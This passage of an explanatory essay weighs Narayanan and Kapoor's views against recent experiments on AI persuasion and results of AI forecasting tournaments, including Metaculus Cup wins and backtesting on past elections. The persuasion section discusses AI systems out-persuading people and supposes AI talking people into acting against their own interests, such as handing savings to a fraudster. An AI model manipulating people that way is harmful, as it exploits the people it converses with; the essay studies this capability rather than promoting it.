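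Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to its ability to produce a lot of information quickly. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The result doesn't show whether speed or volume mattered more, because the restriction reduced both. Separating them would require comparing an AI that sends long messages slowly with one that sends short messages immediately. The coaching may also have closed part of the gap.

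The tie gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since the AI didn't have better arguments than the best people when both had the same time and space. But outside an experiment, nobody has to slow an AI down. Even if each of its sentences is no more persuasive than an expert's, the whole conversation can be much more persuasive because it contains more relevant facts. Speaking would probably reduce this advantage, because people can't listen much faster than a person can talk.

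The donations don't test the essay's exact prediction either. Giving to Save the Children costs money, but most donors wouldn't say they had acted against their own interests. Persuading people to hand over their savings to a fraudster is much harder.

People may also become harder to persuade. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argued that people who sense that someone is working against their goals analyse what is happening and adapt. The experiments averaged fewer than three conversations per participant, so they can't show how well people would resist after years of talking to persuasive machines.

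### Forecasting and practice on the past

People were still ahead of AI at forecasting in February 2026. Metaculus (2026) announced a continuous comparison of the two, and projected that AI could overtake the forecasters on its site as a group by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

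An analysis in July by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters, the best human forecasters. In a 2015 study, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, warns against reading too much into tournaments and compares them to exhibition matches. With hundreds of entrants, the winner of a single Cup was probably lucky as well as good. Three AIs finishing in the top five is harder to explain by luck, though they may have made similar forecasts and been lucky together. The July result was also a statistical tie.

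The author still thinks AI has an enormous advantage in speed. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take him a week, so it can work out how often similar events have happened where a person would rely on judgement. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's website. A good human forecaster might have been able to get the same information, but probably wouldn't have spent the time on one question among many.

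Developers can also speed up the practice by using past elections. An election forecast normally gets no feedback until the votes are in, which may take a year. A developer can instead give a system only the information available before a past election, ask for a forecast and compare it with the result. The developer can then erase the system's memory, change its instructions and try again, which wouldn't work with a person because they would remember who won.

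AI could run thousands of such trials in a day, so it can practise this skill without waiting for people to adopt it, contrary to the general argument in Narayanan's slides. The method has its own reality gap, because practice scores will overstate the system's ability if any later news has leaked into its training, and patterns from past events may not hold in future ones.

Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. They seem to have been about right. He also met a developer whose AI had turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The result is impressive but hard to interpret, because thousands of people bet on such markets and the losers attract less attention. The developer's company didn't finish in the top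 five of the September Cup.

AI matching superforecasters contradicts only a strong version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. If people were already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI would catch up and then stop improving, which is consistent with the results so far. A growing AI lead over the next few tournaments would show that people were not near the limit. A fair test would also include teams of good forecasters with simple software, whom Narayanan and Kapoor expected to be hardest to beat.

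The Cup's questions also leave out much of what governments and companies want to know, such as how a new law would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts there think it still trails superforecasters on them. Practice on past events helps less with these questions, because a developer can look up what happened after a government passed a law, but not what would have happened if it hadn't.
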